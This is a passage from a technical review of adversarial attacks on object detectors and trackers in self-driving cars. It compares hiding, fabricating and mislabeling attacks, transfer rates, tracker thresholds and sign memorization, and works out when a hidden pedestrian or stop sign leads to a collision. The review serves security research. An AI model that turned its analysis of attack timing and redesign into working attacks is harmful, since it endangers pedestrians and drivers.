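With RT-DETR, the cap of 10 discards 58% of the normal detections to remove an 8% slowdown that was not causing any missed deadlines. The cap is not worthwhile at this budget. It might be at 32/255, but the group did not test it there. The 58% includes detections with confidence as low as 0.25, and nobody checked which of them were correct, so the loss of real objects could be much smaller.

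Even a strict cap on boxes doesn't keep the tracker's workload low. If 10 phantom boxes get through in every frame and the tracker keeps a track for each one for 30 frames, about 300 tracks can still build up.

Training the detector to resist floods avoids the risk of discarding real objects by capping the number of boxes. *Can't Slow Me Down* (2025) trains detectors on attacked images and sets the number of boxes to tolerate based on the hardware. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second.

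Shapira and colleagues point out that if NMS is stopped after a fixed time, a frame without finished detections is also a success for the attacker. Caps keep only the highest-scoring boxes, and Gu and colleagues tested theirs only against an attacker who didn't know about it. An attacker who did know could give 10 phantom boxes higher scores than a real pedestrian. The tracker would still run on time, but it would never receive the pedestrian's box because the cap had discarded it, so the flooding attack would also be a vanishing attack.

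## Whether the ranking holds when one method pursues every goal

Vanishing attacks have the best transfer results so far, and targeted mislabeling has some of the worst. But most of that ranking comes from comparing papers that used different detectors, budgets and definitions of success. Some teams have pursued two or more goals, which removes some of these differences. Their rankings vary, and in one case the order reversed when the camera moved from indoors to outdoors.

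### One photograph, three victims

The TOG attacks of Chow and colleagues share an update rule and a budget, so they should be suitable for comparing goals. The only transfer results that Chow and colleagues give for each goal come from the photograph of a person and a bicycle, with SSD300 as the surrogate. On SSD512, vanishing transferred fully, fabrication transferred partly, and mislabeling did not transfer as intended, which matches the usual ranking.

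The order changed on the version of YOLOv3 with a small backbone, where the fabrication attack still produced false objects but the vanishing attack didn't make the person and bicycle disappear. Neither attack transferred to YOLOv3 with its larger Darknet backbone. Chow and colleagues contradict themselves about the least-likely-label attack on this detector, writing both that it caused errors and that it failed.

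The universal vanishing perturbation, trained on thousands of images instead of fitted to this one, affected all three victim models, but only SSD512 lost both objects. The two YOLOv3 models made other mistakes, such as extra boxes or wrong labels.

Fabrication had its intended effect on two of the three victim models, the fitted vanishing attack worked on one, and mislabeling worked on none. Fabrication also had the easiest goal, since any extra box counted as a success. One photograph is too little to show how often each attack transfers, and this one may be unusual, since untargeted perturbations from SSD300 clearly lowered the Darknet model's mAP over the full test set.

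### Hiding and inventing a stop sign

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, ran a much larger comparison of two goals, using printed attacks filmed with phones. To hide a real stop sign, they covered 20% to 25% of it with stickers. They optimized the stickers to lower the detector's confidence in the sign and to push the features in the detector's hidden layers away from those of a clean sign. To invent a stop sign, they printed a poster 60 cm square. The pattern at its centre works at close range, and the whole poster works from farther away, where it fills only a few pixels.

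They computed both attacks on YOLOv3 and ran the videos through other detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.5. R-FCN, like Faster R-CNN, is a two-stage detector. These are the shares of frames in which each attack succeeded:

| Victim | Hiding, indoors | Fabrication, indoors | Hiding, outdoors | Fabrication, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 21.0% | 51.8% | 10.0% | 48.2% |
| SSD | 71.6% | 0% | 46.0% | 8.4% |
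| R-FCN | 52.6% | 20.0% | 19.2% | 47.4% |
| Mask R-CNN | 49.7% | 2.0% | 9.0% | 56.2% |

Hiding and fabrication each lead in four of the eight comparisons. Indoors, hiding averages 49% and fabrication 18%. Outdoors, hiding averages 21% and fabrication 40%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Mask R-CNN learned to be very sensitive to stop signs, which would make a real sign hard to hide and a false one easy to fabricate. This explanation fits the outdoor videos but not the indoor ones, where the same detector missed the real sign in half the frames and almost never reported the false one.

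The scene seems a better explanation. Stop signs belong on streets, so an outdoor background should make a detector more likely to report one, whether it is real or not. In a white-box test, Zhao and colleagues pasted the stickered sign into 10,000 digital images, which rules out differences in lighting and cameras. The stickers hid a sign on a pole from YOLOv3 in 89% of indoor scenes and 73% of outdoor ones, and from Faster R-CNN in 93% and 74%. Removing the pole made the sign easier to hide in every case. These results are more direct evidence that detectors use context than the relabeling experiments, though they concern hiding a real sign rather than producing a wrong label.

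The comparison is also weak because the stickers and the poster, though from the same team, came from different methods and work best at different distances. On YOLOv3 itself, the stickers succeeded in 89% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but only 70% at 10 to 15 metres. The poster did best close up, with over 98% success at 5 to 10 metres on a cloudy day. The success rate for a whole video therefore depends on how long the camera spends at each distance.

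The clips for SSD had to be shorter, starting about 12.5 metres away, because SSD couldn't detect even an ordinary stop sign beyond 15 metres. Starting closer should have favoured the poster, yet hiding did far better. But hiding looks easy against a detector that often misses signs anyway, and the transfer results don't include miss rates for an ordinary sign.

Changing the surrogate mattered even more than changing the goal. Stickers computed on Faster R-CNN hid the sign outdoors in 78% of frames on SSD, 72% on R-FCN and 58% on Mask R-CNN. The team reports no transfer results for fabrication posters computed on Faster R-CNN. Comparing these stickers with the YOLOv3 poster would put hiding ahead on all three victims, but when both attacks use YOLOv3 as the surrogate, fabrication has the higher success rate on two of them. Comparisons across papers can easily mix surrogates in the same way.

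### One patch that changes its goal

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchPatch*, came closer to an even comparison by giving a single patch two goals. In ordinary light, the detector should still recognize the traffic sign that carries the patch. Under projected light of one colour it should miss the sign, and under another colour it should give the sign a chosen wrong label. These are the white-box success rates on digital images:

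| Detector | Hiding | Mislabeling |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| YOLOv5 | 91.2% | 75.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 90.6% | 85.1% |

For both goals, an attack counts as a success only if the detector also detects the sign correctly in ordinary light. Hiding has a higher success rate than relabeling on every detector, by 4 to 16 points. Because the patch and the detector are the same for both goals, this is fairly good evidence that hiding a sign is easier than relabeling it when the attacker has full access. Some of the gap could still come from the colour assigned to each goal or from how heavily the loss weighted each goal.

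The gap is also small compared with the drop in mislabeling attacks' success rates when they are transferred to another detector. If hiding transfers much better than mislabeling, most of the difference must come from the transfer itself, which these white-box rates do not measure.

### Attacking the outline of a person

In *To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) attacked nine detectors with three goals: making a person vanish, giving the person any wrong label, and moving the person's box. They changed only pixels along or near the outlines of the body and its parts, up to 5% of the person's area, but those pixels could take any colour.

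With full access to the detector, mislabeling appears slightly easier than vanishing. Mislabeling left fewer people correctly detected on eight of the nine detectors. On Faster R-CNN, 2.0% of people were still detected as people after the vanishing attack and 1.2% after mislabeling. On a Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone, the figures were 10.7% and 3.9%.

The success rules produce at least part of this advantage. A vanishing attack fails on a person if the detector still draws a confident box with an IoU above 0.5, whatever its label. A mislabeling attack fails only if that box also has the correct label, so it succeeds when the person either disappears or gets a new label.

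The rule for moving the box has a similar problem. Zhang and colleagues measured how well the box fitted the person, with 1 as a perfect fit and a missing box scored as zero. DETR's average fell from 0.94 to 0.11, but a detector that missed nearly everyone would score as low as one that misplaced every box.

Only the vanishing attack was tested on unseen detectors. It changed about 15% of each person's pixels and was computed on three surrogate detectors together. With Faster R-CNN, YOLOv3 and SSD512 as surrogates, the share of people detected by 15 other models fell by 22 points on average, from 94% to 72%. With YOLOX, DETR and the Swin model, it fell by only 12 points. The unseen detectors therefore still found most people, although the attack hid nearly everyone when the attacker had full access to the detector.

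The test is more informative than most because it has a clean-image baseline for every victim. It also shows how much the form of a patch matters. A square patch computed on the first set of surrogates lowered the detection rate by only about 4 points. Placing the changed pixels along the outline, with the same goal, surrogates and victims, made the attack more than five times as effective. A good vanishing patch in one paper and a poor fabrication patch in another could easily differ by that much for reasons unrelated to their goals.

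### Zero accuracy on ATSS

Cai and colleagues also used their balanced ensemble for both vanishing and mislabeling. It combines several surrogates and adjusts their weights using queries to the victim. Used for vanishing, it cut the mAP of ATSS, an unseen one-stage detector, from 0.54 to 0.00 with 10 queries. GARSDC, which relies much more on queries, needed 1,837 to reach 0.04.

Targeted mislabeling attacks using the same five surrogates produced the chosen label on 53% to 78% of images, depending on the victim. These rates can't be compared directly with the complete success of the vanishing attack, because the mislabeling attacks had half as many queries and different victims, and Cai and colleagues give no perturbation budget for the ATSS test.

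The scores also measure different things. An mAP of zero means ATSS had almost no correct detections left, but some objects could have kept their boxes and received wrong labels. The test doesn't show how well the vanishing attack transfers without feedback, because there is no ATSS result from before the first query.

### Object counts after transfer

Object counts describe the error better than mAP does. In the driving-image study by Chen and colleagues, the attack on Faster R-CNN transferred almost perfectly to Mask R-CNN when measured by mAP alone, but it produced far more false objects on Faster R-CNN than on Mask R-CNN.

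Their agreement score, which compares location and label, also shows that the victim's errors differed from the surrogate's. Nearly all of the victim's detections under attack were wrong, but average agreement fell as low as 0 for the most similar pairs of models.

This suggests that false objects transfer less well than the loss of correct ones, which favours vanishing. However, the attack was untargeted, and errors can cancel out in the counts. If a detector reports ten objects both before and after an attack, nothing may have changed, or it may have missed five real objects and reported five false ones.

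### Three rankings from the same results

Even a perfectly controlled experiment would give different rankings under different success rules. Suppose an attacker has 100 photographs, each with one stop sign that the victim detects correctly. The attacker computes three perturbations for each photograph on the same surrogate, one per goal, and the victim produces these invented results:

| Intended error | No error | Sign missed | Chosen wrong label | Another wrong label | Extra object, sign still correct |
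|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | 45 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Fabrication | 40 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 50 |
| Mislabeling | 20 | 35 | 20 | 15 | 10 |

Suppose also that 10 of the 50 extra objects in the fabrication row have the class and position the attacker wanted. Three reasonable rules then give these success rates:

| Success rule | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any error | 55% | 60% | 80% |
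| The intended error, with any extra object counting as fabrication | 40% | 50% | 20% |
| The intended error, with fabrication limited to the chosen class and place | 40% | 10% | 20% |

Mislabeling ranks first under the loosest rule, fabrication under the middle rule, and vanishing under the strictest. The loosest rule resembles an untargeted test, and the middle rule is close to Chow and colleagues' formulas. The strictest rule is the fairest for comparing fabrication with mislabeling, because it requires both to produce a chosen class in a chosen place.

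The full table is more useful than any of these rates. It shows, for example, that the mislabeling attack made the victim detector miss the sign almost as often as the vanishing attack did. An attacker who only wants the stop sign to go unrecognized would choose mislabeling, because the sign went unrecognized in 70 photographs with that attack, compared with 50 for vanishing.

### A fair test of the goals

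None of the experiments above provides such a table for all three goals on unseen detectors. A fair test would use the same photographs, surrogates, victims, budget and number of steps for every goal. TOG would be a reasonable starting point, with the addition of the longer runs and random resizing that helped other attacks transfer. Both the surrogates and the victims should include a two-stage, a one-stage and a transformer detector, and at least one victim should be trained on different data.

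A confidence score of 0.5 can mean different things on different detectors, so the threshold must be chosen carefully. One solution is to set each victim's threshold before the attack so that all of them make the same number of false detections on clean images. Otherwise, vanishing will be easier against a victim with a strict threshold, and fabrication will be easier against one with a loose threshold.

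For each attack, the experimenter would match the victim detector's boxes to the original objects by overlap, then compare the labels. Each object would go into one category: unchanged, missed, given the attacker's chosen label, given another label, or reported under both its old label and a new one. The experimenter would count extra boxes separately and record how many had the class and position the attacker chose.

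The same table for clean images and for images with random noise of equal size would show how many errors occur without an attack. If a victim detector misses 15% of signs on clean images and 40% under attack, the attack accounts for 25 points. If random noise alone raises the miss rate to 30%, only 10 of those points come from the adversarial pattern.

The test would take little compute. With three goals, three surrogates and 1,000 photographs, it needs 9,000 perturbations. Chow and colleagues' attacks took roughly a second each for 10 steps, so the whole set would take about two and a half hours on a single graphics card, or about three days at 300 steps. With 1,000 photographs, a success rate near 40% would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, small enough for the test to detect the large differences that each side of the dispute predicts.

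The mislabeling row would be the most informative. If label changes are inherently hard to transfer, many failed attempts should end with a missed object or an unintended label. If the attacks are too weak, most failures should leave the detection unchanged, and longer optimization should produce the chosen label in those cases.

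## How tracking across frames changes which attacks work

The software that plans a car's path acts on tracks, which a tracker builds by linking detections of the same object from frame to frame. Because the tracker discards many of the detector's brief mistakes, some attack goals that are easy to reach in one frame become very hard to reach over a whole drive, while others become easier. Even a fair test on single photographs therefore couldn't show which attack is most useful against a car.

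### How a track begins and ends

For each new frame, the tracker predicts where every tracked object should now be. Most trackers do this with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that estimates an object's position and velocity and revises both as new measurements arrive. The tracker then matches the predicted boxes to the detector's new boxes, usually by how much they overlap, and corrects each matched track.

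Suppose the centre of a car's box is at pixel 400 and its estimated velocity is 5 pixels per frame. The tracker predicts that the centre will be at 405 in the next frame. If the detector finds it at 409 and the filter weights the prediction and the detection equally, the new position is 407 and the estimated velocity rises slightly. If the detector misses the car in the following frame, the tracker keeps the track and moves the box at the estimated velocity.

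Two thresholds control when tracks begin and end. *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) calls them H and R. The tracker creates a track only after the detector has found an object in H consecutive frames, which filters out brief false detections. It deletes a track only after R consecutive frames without a match, so an occasional missed detection doesn't end the track. Jia and colleagues use recommended values of 0.2 seconds for H and 2 seconds for R, or 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second, but say that real systems usually use smaller values.

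### The arithmetic of runs

If an attack succeeds in each frame with probability p, independently of the other frames, it succeeds in n particular frames in a row with probability pⁿ. At 90% per frame, an attack that hides an object succeeds in ten frames in a row 35% of the time, but in sixty in a row only 0.2% of the time. Even at 98% per frame, it succeeds in sixty in a row just 30% of the time. An attack that fabricates an object needs to succeed in only six frames in a row, which happens 53% of the time at 90% per frame.

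An attacker usually has more than one chance at such a run. The next table gives the probabilities over five seconds of video, or 150 frames, with H = 6 and R = 60:

| Success per frame | Delete an existing track | Create a phantom track | Keep a real object from ever getting a track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Almost 0% | 16% | 1% |
| 50% | Almost 0% | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | 99% |
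| 90% | 2% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 98% | 76% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Deleting an existing track is by far the hardest of these tasks. Jia and colleagues concluded that an attack on detection alone has to succeed in more than 98% of frames, because fooling 59 out of 60 is not enough, and that no existing attack came close to that rate.

That requirement applies only to an object that already has a track. A vanishing attack is much easier if it works from the moment the object comes into view, because every miss resets the count of six detections needed to create a track. A patch on a pedestrian's coat is there from the start, so it may only need to prevent a track from forming, while a projector that switches on as the car approaches has to make the tracker delete an existing one.

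Creating a phantom is also easier than preventing a track at the lower success rates in the table, which matter most for transfer attacks. A phantom needs only one run of six detections, while an attack that hides an object has to prevent every such run. The calculation assumes that the phantom's boxes overlap enough from frame to frame for the tracker to link them. An attack that scatters boxes to new places in each frame would do worse.

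### Why successes and failures cluster

At 30 miles per hour, a car moves about 45 centimetres between frames, so consecutive images are nearly identical and an attack that works in one will probably work in the next.

Clustering can make a vanishing attack much more effective. If an attack works in every frame of nine drives and in no frame of a tenth, its success rate per frame is 90%, as in the earlier example, but sixty missed detections in a row now occur in 90% of drives instead of 0.2%. Clustering can also make a fabrication attack less effective. If a phantom appears in every frame of half the drives and never in the others, it gets a track 50% of the time, compared with 70% for independent frames with the same average.

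An attack's failures can also cluster by distance. Zhao and colleagues' stickers hid a stop sign less often at 10 to 15 metres than from farther away. Every approaching car passes through that range, so the failures there recur on every drive. An average over all frames doesn't show this, so an attack can look useful even if the detector reliably finds the sign at one distance.

### Moving a box instead of erasing it

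Jia and colleagues found that an attacker can do more by moving a box for a few frames than by erasing it. Their attack replaces a car's real box with a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the shifted box to the car's track and estimates that the car is moving sideways. When the attack stops, the track continues in the false direction.

If the track has moved far enough, the real car's box no longer matches it. For example, two boxes of the same height, each 100 pixels wide and offset sideways by 60 pixels, have an IoU of 0.25, so a tracker that requires 0.3 would treat the real car as a new object. With the recommended settings, the car then has no track for 0.2 seconds, while its old track can keep drifting for two seconds.

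The group tested this on 20 driving clips, chosen by hand from 100 random ones, with YOLOv3 as the detector. An attack succeeded if the car's real box no longer matched any existing track once the attack ended. Moving the box took two to three frames on average to succeed, and three were nearly always enough. Only erasing the box over the same three frames succeeded at most 25% of the time. With a single attacked frame, moving the box succeeded 30% of the time in one test and 50% in another, which differed in how much weight the filter gave new detections.

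These results are stronger evidence about trackers than about what an attacker can make a detector do. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *ControlLoc* that Jia and colleagues set the positions of the false boxes by hand instead of taking them from an attacked detector. When Ma's group reproduced the patch method Jia and colleagues described, it succeeded 21% of the time on digital images and never in physical tests.

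Later methods closed much of that gap. *Towards the Practicality of the Adversarial Attack on Object Tracking* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) attacked two frames in each of ten clips and succeeded 90% of the time on YOLOv3 and 80% on the camera detector of Baidu's Apollo driving system. *ControlLoc* succeeded 98.1% of the time on average across combinations of four detectors and four trackers, and 79% of the time with the pattern on a monitor at the back of a real car.

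The high success rates in *ControlLoc* depend on full access to the detector. The attack only needs to know the conditions under which the tracker matches a detection to a track, so it can work across trackers. It would probably succeed far less often on an unseen detector, because it has to remove one box and create another in a particular place, and attacks that aim for much simpler errors often cause different ones.

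### Traffic signs that stay in memory

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports road tests of published hiding attacks on the traffic-sign functions of four commercial cars. Some attacks worked every time against particular functions, but this success did not generalize to the others. Average success rates were almost ten times lower than in the original papers.

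One likely reason is a design the study calls spatial memorization. Once the system has detected a sign for long enough, it keeps the sign in memory until the car passes the sign's location, even if the detector loses it. In the road tests, the cars needed at most one second to memorize a sign, and a driver approaching at normal speed can usually see one for two to five seconds.

The usual per-frame success rate doesn't account for this memory. Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in every frame of the first half of a car's approach, but in none of the second half. Its success rate is 50%, but the attack fails because the car still memorizes the sign. If a fabrication attack produces a false stop sign in the same frames, its success rate is also 50%, but it succeeds completely because the car memorizes the false sign.

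The study therefore divides the approach into stretches, each as long as the distance the car covers while it memorizes a sign. If the sign is visible over a distance d, the car's speed is v and memorizing takes time t, there are m = d / (v · t) stretches. The new measures are:

Hiding success = f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

Appearing success = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − f_m)

Here fⱼ is the attack's success rate in stretch j, and the study calls fabrication "appearing". A hiding attack has to work in every stretch, while an appearing attack has to work in only one. With three stretches, a hiding attack with a 90% success rate in each succeeds 73% of the time overall, while an appearing attack with a rate of only 40% in each succeeds 78% of the time. With five stretches and a 50% rate in each, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and appearing 97%.

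### Hiding a stop sign for a whole approach

To apply these measures, the study printed three published hiding attacks and measured them outdoors on stop signs. Two came from Eykholt and colleagues and from Zhao and colleagues, and the third, FTE, was computed on YOLOv5. These are the white-box results:

| Distance | Eykholt and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
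| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The average and the result for the whole approach are far apart because a hiding attack can fail if it is weak at just one range. FTE works most of the time very close to the sign and far away from it, but at 15 to 20 metres the detector finds the sign in almost every frame. The near-perfect rates beyond 20 metres may be partly due to the sign appearing small, since detectors tend to miss distant signs even without an attack.

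The study also tested transfer to six other detectors, including YOLOv8, DETR and two versions of Faster R-CNN. The three attacks hid the sign in 36% to 43% of frames on average, but they succeeded over the whole approach only 11% to 14.5% of the time.

Two of the attacks succeeded more often over the whole approach on unseen detectors than on their own surrogates. Eykholt and colleagues' attack, for example, succeeded 14.5% of the time on unseen detectors (transfer) and 6.6% of the time on its surrogate (white-box). At individual distances, its average transfer rate was always at least 29.6%, while its white-box rate fell as low as 10%. The transfer rates are averages over six detectors, so one or two that were easily fooled could account for much of the result.

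The drop from about 39% of frames to 13% of whole approaches resembles the poor results on commercial cars, and *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* treats memorization as a possible major cause of both. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the cars also had different cameras and detectors from the research models, and either difference could have made the attacks fail without any memory of the sign.

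### When appearing overtakes hiding

The clearest comparison of the two goals uses a hiding and an appearing attack from the same earlier paper, by Zhao and colleagues:

| Setting | Hiding, per frame | Hiding, whole approach | Appearing, per frame | Appearing, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 87.1% | 45.1% | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Transfer to six detectors | 38.9% | 12.4% | 31.7% | 64.2% |

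Per frame, hiding attacks succeed three times as often as appearing attacks in the white-box test and slightly more often on transfer. But over the whole approach, appearing attacks succeed about twice as often as hiding attacks in the white-box test and five times as often on transfer.

The appearing attack's per-frame rate is slightly higher on transfer than white-box, but its result over the whole approach is much lower, probably because the victim detectors differ widely in how often they report the poster. If one detector reports it in most frames and another never does, the average per-frame rate can be decent even though the attack fails completely on the second detector.

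A change that greatly improves an attack's success per frame can add little to its success over a whole approach. When the study added Zhao and colleagues' pairing of close-range and long-range patterns to an appearing attack based on Eykholt and colleagues' method, white-box success per frame rose from 67.6% to 82.8%. Success over the whole approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler poster already worked at some point on nearly every approach.

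The study calculated these results for whole approaches from the formulas rather than measuring them on cars. Its road tests covered only hiding attacks, so it doesn't show that a commercial car would memorize the false sign 64% of the time. The study also had to reproduce the posters from their published descriptions because their creators had not released the code.

The results also depend heavily on how quickly the car memorizes a sign. The study averages over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour and over memorizing times from 0.05 seconds to 1 second. Applying its formula to Zhao and colleagues' white-box hiding rates at 30 miles per hour gives about 70% success when memorizing takes a full second, 50% when it takes half a second, and only 3% when it takes a tenth of a second. The reported 45.1% therefore averages widely different success rates. Hiding remains a serious threat to a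 car that needs a full second, at least when the attacker has access to the detector.

The formulas also treat the stretches as independent, which overstates the gap between hiding and appearing when success clusters by drive or by detector. If an attack works either throughout an approach or not at all, hiding and appearing succeed equally often at equal per-frame rates. The study calculates each victim detector's result before averaging over all six, which captures some of this clustering but would still miss differences in light or weather between drives.

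The car's memory can hinder or help targeted mislabeling, depending on the attacker's goal. To make the car memorize a speed limit sign in place of a stop sign, the attacker has to hide the stop sign in every stretch and produce the speed limit sign in at least one, which is at least as hard as hiding alone. If a false sign beside the real one is enough, the car's memory helps the attacker.

### Pedestrians and vehicles

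The reversal is probably strongest for traffic signs, because signs don't move. A car can safely keep a stop sign in memory until it has passed the sign's location. A pedestrian may be somewhere else two seconds later, so the tracker has to predict the pedestrian's movement from old detections and delete the track if no new ones arrive.

If an attack hides a pedestrian who already has a track, the tracker can drop that track after R misses, whereas a memorized sign would remain. The tracker also drops a phantom pedestrian after R frames unless the attack keeps producing it. Fabrication therefore still needs fewer successful frames than deletion, but a phantom pedestrian doesn't last as long as a false sign.

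The reversal may not occur for a vanishing attack that is present from the start. With H = 6, a patch that hides a pedestrian in 80% of frames would keep the tracker from starting a track in 99% of five-second approaches, if detections were independent across frames. But if the patch failed at one particular distance, just 0.2 seconds of failure would be enough to start a track. The patch's success rate at each distance therefore matters as much for pedestrians as for signs, but most pedestrian patch studies report only an average.

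Experiments on vehicle tracking show that many phantoms can get past a tracker. In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) attacked YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 in a driving simulator and passed the detections to four trackers. Their perturbation raised the detectors' confidence and shrank the boxes, much as the flooding attacks do, but they measured its effect on tracking accuracy instead of delay.

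One of their measures, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), is 1 minus the number of errors divided by the number of real objects. The errors are missed objects, false objects and changes of identity. In the worst case MOTA fell to −773%, meaning the tracker made almost nine errors for every real object. A second score, which balances detection against consistent identities and can't fall below zero, dropped from 53–56% to 15–17% for the trackers that used YOLOv3's detections. For those that used YOLOv4's, it fell to 25–27%.

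The four trackers differed by only about two points under attack when they used the same detector, so none protected much better than the others. The attack updated its perturbation by one step per frame, and tracking was largely unaffected in the first frames, when there were few false boxes. This fits how trackers create tracks, since false detections have little effect unless they persist long enough to become tracks.

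It is less clear whether those tracks would matter to a car. With a single perturbation for all frames, most of the false objects were birds on YOLOv3 and chairs on YOLOv4. Wu and colleagues point out that driving systems mainly track vehicles and often filter out such boxes. An attacker would then need to create false objects of a relevant class. The attacks also had full access to the detectors, so the results show how errors pass from a detector to a tracker, but not how well the attacks transfer to an unseen detector.

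Some trackers also compare how objects look, which makes certain attacks less effective. *F&F Attack* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) combines vanishing and fabrication by erasing an object's true box and surrounding it with false ones. When the true box returns, the tracker may link it to one of the false tracks. But Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) note in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* that this attack was ineffective against advanced trackers with appearance matching.

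Wang and Man's group instead attacked the tracker without causing detection errors. A person or robot moves close to a pedestrian and changes speed in a way that the Kalman filter predicts badly, so the tracker swaps their identities. The group computed these movements for SORT, a simple tracker, and the attack succeeded against it every time in simulation. The same movements worked up to 93% of the time against five other trackers. Simplified versions that people could perform succeeded up to 45% of the time in real-world tests.

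The transfer rate is probably high because trackers share more of their design than detectors do. All six predict movement with a Kalman filter or a close variant, so a movement that misleads one is likely to mislead the others. Three of the five other trackers also match objects by appearance, which did not rule the attack out. A detector that resisted every perturbation would not prevent this failure, because the attack worked even though every reported box was correct.

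## Which failure does most harm to driving decisions

A detection error that reaches the planning software, or planner, can lead to a collision, a needless stop or no change at all, depending on where the error happens, how long it lasts and how fast the car is moving.

### Missed objects and stopping distance

Missed objects are arguably the worst failure because a planner can't avoid an object that is missing from its input. It can still brake for one that has the wrong label or is slightly out of place.

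A car that travels at speed v and brakes at a constant rate a needs this distance to stop:

d = v² / (2a)

A car travelling at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) and braking firmly at 6 m/s² needs 400 / 12, or 33 metres, to stop. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane and the detector can first find them at 50 metres. If the tracker takes 0.2 seconds to start a track, the car travels another 4 metres and begins to brake at 46 metres, which leaves 13 metres to spare. The car covers those 13 metres in about 0.6 seconds. If an attack hides the pedestrian for longer than that, braking alone cannot prevent a collision, even if the attack then stops working.

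A car that brakes too late to stop hits the pedestrian at a speed of √(v² − 2aD), where v is its initial speed, a is its deceleration and D is its distance from the pedestrian when braking starts. For a car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 6 m/s², the impact speed is 6.3 m/s if braking starts 30 metres away and 10 m/s if it starts 25 metres away.

A vanishing attack doesn't have to hide an object for the whole approach, but it does have to hide it around the point where the car must start braking. An attack that begins within the stopping distance is mostly too late to change the outcome, and one that hides a distant object has no effect if the detector finds it again before the car has to brake.

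### Stop sign attacks in a full driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether published vanishing attacks work at the distances that matter for driving. They printed stop signs with the attacks of Eykholt and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and FTE, and filmed them on a real road from 45 metres down to 4. From the videos they measured how often four detectors found each sign at each distance. They then ran a simulated car that used a Kalman-filter tracker and the lane-following planner from Baidu's Apollo, and randomly deleted stop sign detections to match the measured rates.

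In ten runs per attack at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph, no attack made the car run a stop sign it would otherwise have obeyed. Yet the most successful attack hid the sign 71% of the time, averaged over distance.

That average, for Eykholt and colleagues' attack on YOLOv2, is misleading. In these videos, YOLOv2 didn't find even an ordinary sign beyond 20 metres. Its average miss rate for the ordinary sign, calculated in the same way, was 66%, so the attack added only about 5 percentage points.

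Zhao and colleagues' attack on YOLOv3 failed for a different reason. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 metres to stop. The detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames at 15 to 20 metres, so the tracker registered the sign in time for the car to stop.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks for the whole driving system by changing the sign sizes used in training. Earlier attacks weighted all sizes equally. But a sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so as a car approaches at constant speed, the sign appears small in many more frames than large. The share of frames at each size is proportional to 1/s², so a width of 30 pixels is 16 times as common as a width of 120. The group sampled sizes in these proportions, leaving out those that would appear only when the car was too close to stop or the sign was beyond the detector's range.

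These are the shares of runs in which the car ran the stop sign:

| Attack and detector | Speed | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, YOLOv2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

The table leaves out speeds at which the car didn't reliably stop for an ordinary sign. The 10% result also needed an extra loss term to smooth the pattern. On average, the redesign raised the violation rate from 0% to 72%. It raised the hiding rate averaged over distance by only 17 to 21 points, but the improvement came at the distances where it could change the car's decision.

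The original attacks did cause harm under some settings. When the simulated car braked at 3.4 m/s² instead of 6, the original FTE attack on YOLOv5 made it run the sign at 35 mph in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracking settings, and in 50% with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. Gentler braking lengthens the stopping distance from 20 to 36 metres, so the car has to detect the sign while it still looks small, which is when the attack works best.

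The results were much worse for pedestrians than for stop signs. Wang and colleagues simulated a pedestrian wearing a published T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from YOLO detectors. The car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs with the original pattern and 82% with a redesigned one. They give no collision rate for a pedestrian in ordinary clothes, so detector errors may have caused some of these collisions even without an attack. Even so, the stop sign result doesn't justify concluding that published vanishing attacks in general have no effect on driving.

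The simulation may also understate how effective the stop sign attacks can be, because it deleted each detection independently, whereas real misses tend to cluster. A transfer attack would probably be less effective, however. In the combination closest to a transfer test, Zhao and colleagues' sign was shown to a Faster R-CNN that may have differed from the one it was made for, and the detector missed it only 5% of the time.

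### Invented objects and needless stops

A phantom object can hurt people if the car brakes hard in traffic. Suppose a car at 20 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for a phantom while another car follows 20 metres behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide at a closing speed of 9 m/s, about 20 mph. A phantom that makes the car brake for only half a second is far less dangerous, because the car slows only to 17 m/s and the driver behind has more than six seconds to react before the gap closes.

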